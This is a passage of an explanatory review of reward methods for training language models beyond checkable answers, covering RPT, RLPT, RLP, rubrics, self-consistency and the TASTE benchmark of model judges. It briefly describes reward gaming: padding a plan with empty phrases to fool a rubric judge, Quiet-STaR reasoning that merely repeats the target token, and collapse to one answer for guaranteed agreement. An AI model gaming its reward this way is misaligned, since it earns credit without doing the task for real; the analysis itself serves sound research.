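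### Whether these methods leave prediction behind

All three methods change how a model arrives at a prediction, but they still score it against text that somebody wrote. If a web page repeats the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, RPT rewards the guess "ten", RLPT rewards a paraphrase of the myth, and RLP rewards a thought that makes the myth more probable. RLP might penalize a thought that explains why the claim is false.

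RPT and RLP treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a corpus continues "The United" with "States" 60% of the time, "Kingdom" 30% and "Nations" 10%. A model that samples its predictions in those proportions gets an average RPT reward of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while one that always predicts "States" gets 0.6. RPT therefore favors the most common continuation over the calibration that log-loss encourages. RLP's reward is a difference of log-probabilities, so for any given thought it is highest on average when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

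RLPT accepts any sentence with the same meaning as the original. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* goes further and gives partial credit to continuations that are close in meaning. Neither method can reward an argument for being better than the one in the original text. If the corpus contains a long proof and the model finds a shorter one, the shorter proof counts as a failed prediction.

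*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) also contrasts methods that learn from a fixed corpus with its own method, which trains on reasoning tasks that have "truly verifiable rewards". The argument for using a corpus is that text is plentiful and verifiable problems are scarce. In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) call the reliance on verifiable rewards in particular domains a bottleneck for general reasoning. They combine reinforcement learning on pretraining text with active learning, in which the learner helps choose what to learn from.

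### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric replaces the existing text with a list of requirements. A model marks each requirement yes or no, and the reward is the weighted share marked yes. Suppose the task is to plan a study of whether a later school day helps pupils sleep, and two plans receive these marks.

| Requirement | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures sleep before and after the change | 3 | Yes | Yes |
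| Includes schools that keep their old hours | 4 | Yes | No |
| States how many pupils will take part | 1 | No | Yes |
| Explains what happens if pupils drop out | 1 | No | Yes |
| Gives a timetable | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Plan A scores higher because it has a comparison group, without which the study could not separate the effect of the new hours from that of, say, the change of season. With equal weights, plan B would score higher, by 0.8 to 0.4. Much of the judgment about quality is therefore made by whoever chooses the weights before training.

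Any output that satisfies a rubric's items counts as valid, even a plan that no school could afford. Empty phrases can also earn credit. If plan B added "we will consider a comparison group" and the judge accepted this, the plan's reward would rise to 1.0 without any improvement in the design.

A rubric that checks only whether the necessary points are present also encourages the padding that Arunkumar and colleagues observed. Subtracting points for errors or padding would help, but the rubric's writer has to foresee these faults.

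Rubrics make the judge's task easier. *Idea2Plan* (2025) tests whether models can turn a research idea into a plan, and it scores each plan with yes-or-no questions in five sections. It finds that model judges can answer these questions in line with human experts. As with RLPT, the standard comes from an existing text. The questions are based on the paper that researchers wrote about the idea, so a sound plan that takes another approach may lose points.

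*Idea2Plan* evaluates models but does not train them. RLPT is better evidence that a model's judgments can serve as a reward, since its judge had to compare meanings and the trained models improved on separate tests. But that judge was given the real continuation, which helps more than a rubric for an essay can.

### The probability of a reference answer

If a question comes with a reference answer y*, the model can write its reasoning z and receive as its reward the probability it then gives to that answer, q(y* | x, z). No judge is necessary. Suppose three equally likely lines of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.3, which is also the chance that the model would reason and then write exactly y*. In general,

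Σ q(z | x) · q(y* | x, z) = q(y* | x)

so this reward has the same expected value as a verifier that accepts only the exact wording of the reference. It is less noisy, because it credits reasoning that made the right answer more likely even if the model would have happened to write something else.

Under the same identity, the valid set has only one member, so an equally good answer in other words gets no reward. The reward also shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, so the reward is tiny even when the model predicts the answer well. A developer can use the logarithm of the probability instead, but then common words and punctuation contribute to the reward alongside the few tokens that carry the content.

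RLP is a special case in which the reference is the next token of a document, and its results are the strongest support here for rewards of this kind. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also prove that the token's log-probability, averaged over thoughts, never exceeds the log of its average probability over thoughts. Raising the first therefore raises a lower bound on the second.

Quiet-STaR, an earlier method, rewarded reasoning that helped with prediction. Dong and colleagues report that this reward tended to encourage a shortcut, reasoning that simply repeated the target token. They chose exact matching partly to avoid this.

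### Agreement among the model's own samples

The last substitute bases the reward on the model's own answers and uses no outside text. The training program samples many answers to a question, takes the most common one as correct, and rewards every sample that agrees with it. Related methods, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues cite, use the model's confidence as the reward or have the model judge its own answers.

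Rewarding agreement among a model's answers works when its wrong answers differ from one another and its correct answers match. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 questions. It is right 70% of the time on 60 of them and 30% of the time on the other 40, so its accuracy is 54%. If many answers are sampled for each question, the majority is right on the first 60 and wrong on the other 40. Training the model until it always gives the majority answer raises its overall accuracy to 60%, but its accuracy on the other 40 questions falls from 30% to zero.

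The ceiling in this example is the untrained model's accuracy with majority voting. A model might exceed it by applying what it learns from one question to another, but the reward cannot correct an error that most samples share. Sampling from several models may not help either, since different models often make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the model learns to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

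Agreement is also hard to define for text that no program can check, which is where it is most needed as a reward. Two essays on the same subject never match word for word, so a judge would have to decide whether they agree. Even then, rewarding agreement would favor the most predictable essay, which conflicts with breadth and novelty.

### How well models judge research proposals

When a model scores open-ended work to produce a reward, the reward can be no better than the model's judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that judgment on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

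The researchers disagreed so much that the first problem was finding shared preferences to measure. Before the discussions, another researcher shared a given preference 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which such a researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time on those pairs, or 83% on the 50 pairs for which the same person had scored both proposals.

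Frontier models scored between 41% and 60%. Only the best of them, Claude Fable 5, scored higher than chance would explain. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points.

Some of the failure comes from bias rather than a lack of knowledge. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions told the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

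Biases of this kind harm training more than the low accuracy does. If a judge with 60% accuracy erred at random, a fifth of the learning signal would remain, enough for slow progress. But a judge that overvalues proposals that echo the question would teach a model to echo it.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have led to good research. One reader of its online summary calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. *TastyBench* uses a more objective standard, how quickly a paper gathers citations. Frontier models predicted this rate poorly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are also a flawed measure of good research.

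### Whether checkable and open-ended abilities are diverging

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI capabilities improve. If AI performs worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, the transformation could be slower still, because much of people's work can't be checked against a known answer.

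The training methods give a reason to expect such a gap, because RLVR improves a model wherever a verifier exists and the substitutes for open-ended text are weaker. *TASTE* provides some direct evidence, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general agent tests. Nearly all the models tested, which were released between October 2025 and August 2026, scored close to chance regardless of release date.

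Some evidence also suggests that the gap can close. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% on *TASTE* when it reasoned for longer, so at least one model's general ability to reason carried over to judging research. It scored 69% on pairs from different questions, not far below the researchers' 77%. Baig and colleagues think future models could make up the difference.

Training on one kind of text can also help with another. In the RLP experiments, training only on science text raised the mathematics average from 36.0% to 49.2%, slightly more than training only on mathematics did. RPT, trained on competition mathematics, raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro's law questions from 42.0% to 44.5% and on its history questions from 61.5% to 63.0%. The law and history gains are small, and every question in both sets of experiments had an answer key, so the results show transfer between subjects but not to tasks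 without a checkable answer.

There is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing a trend requires repeated measurements of open-ended work on which experts agree, and *TASTE* has 92 pairs left after strict filtering. Low scores may also partly reflect the difficulty of predicting particular researchers' tastes. A more informative test would give the same open-ended tasks to one model before and after RLVR, with judges who did not know which version had written each answer.
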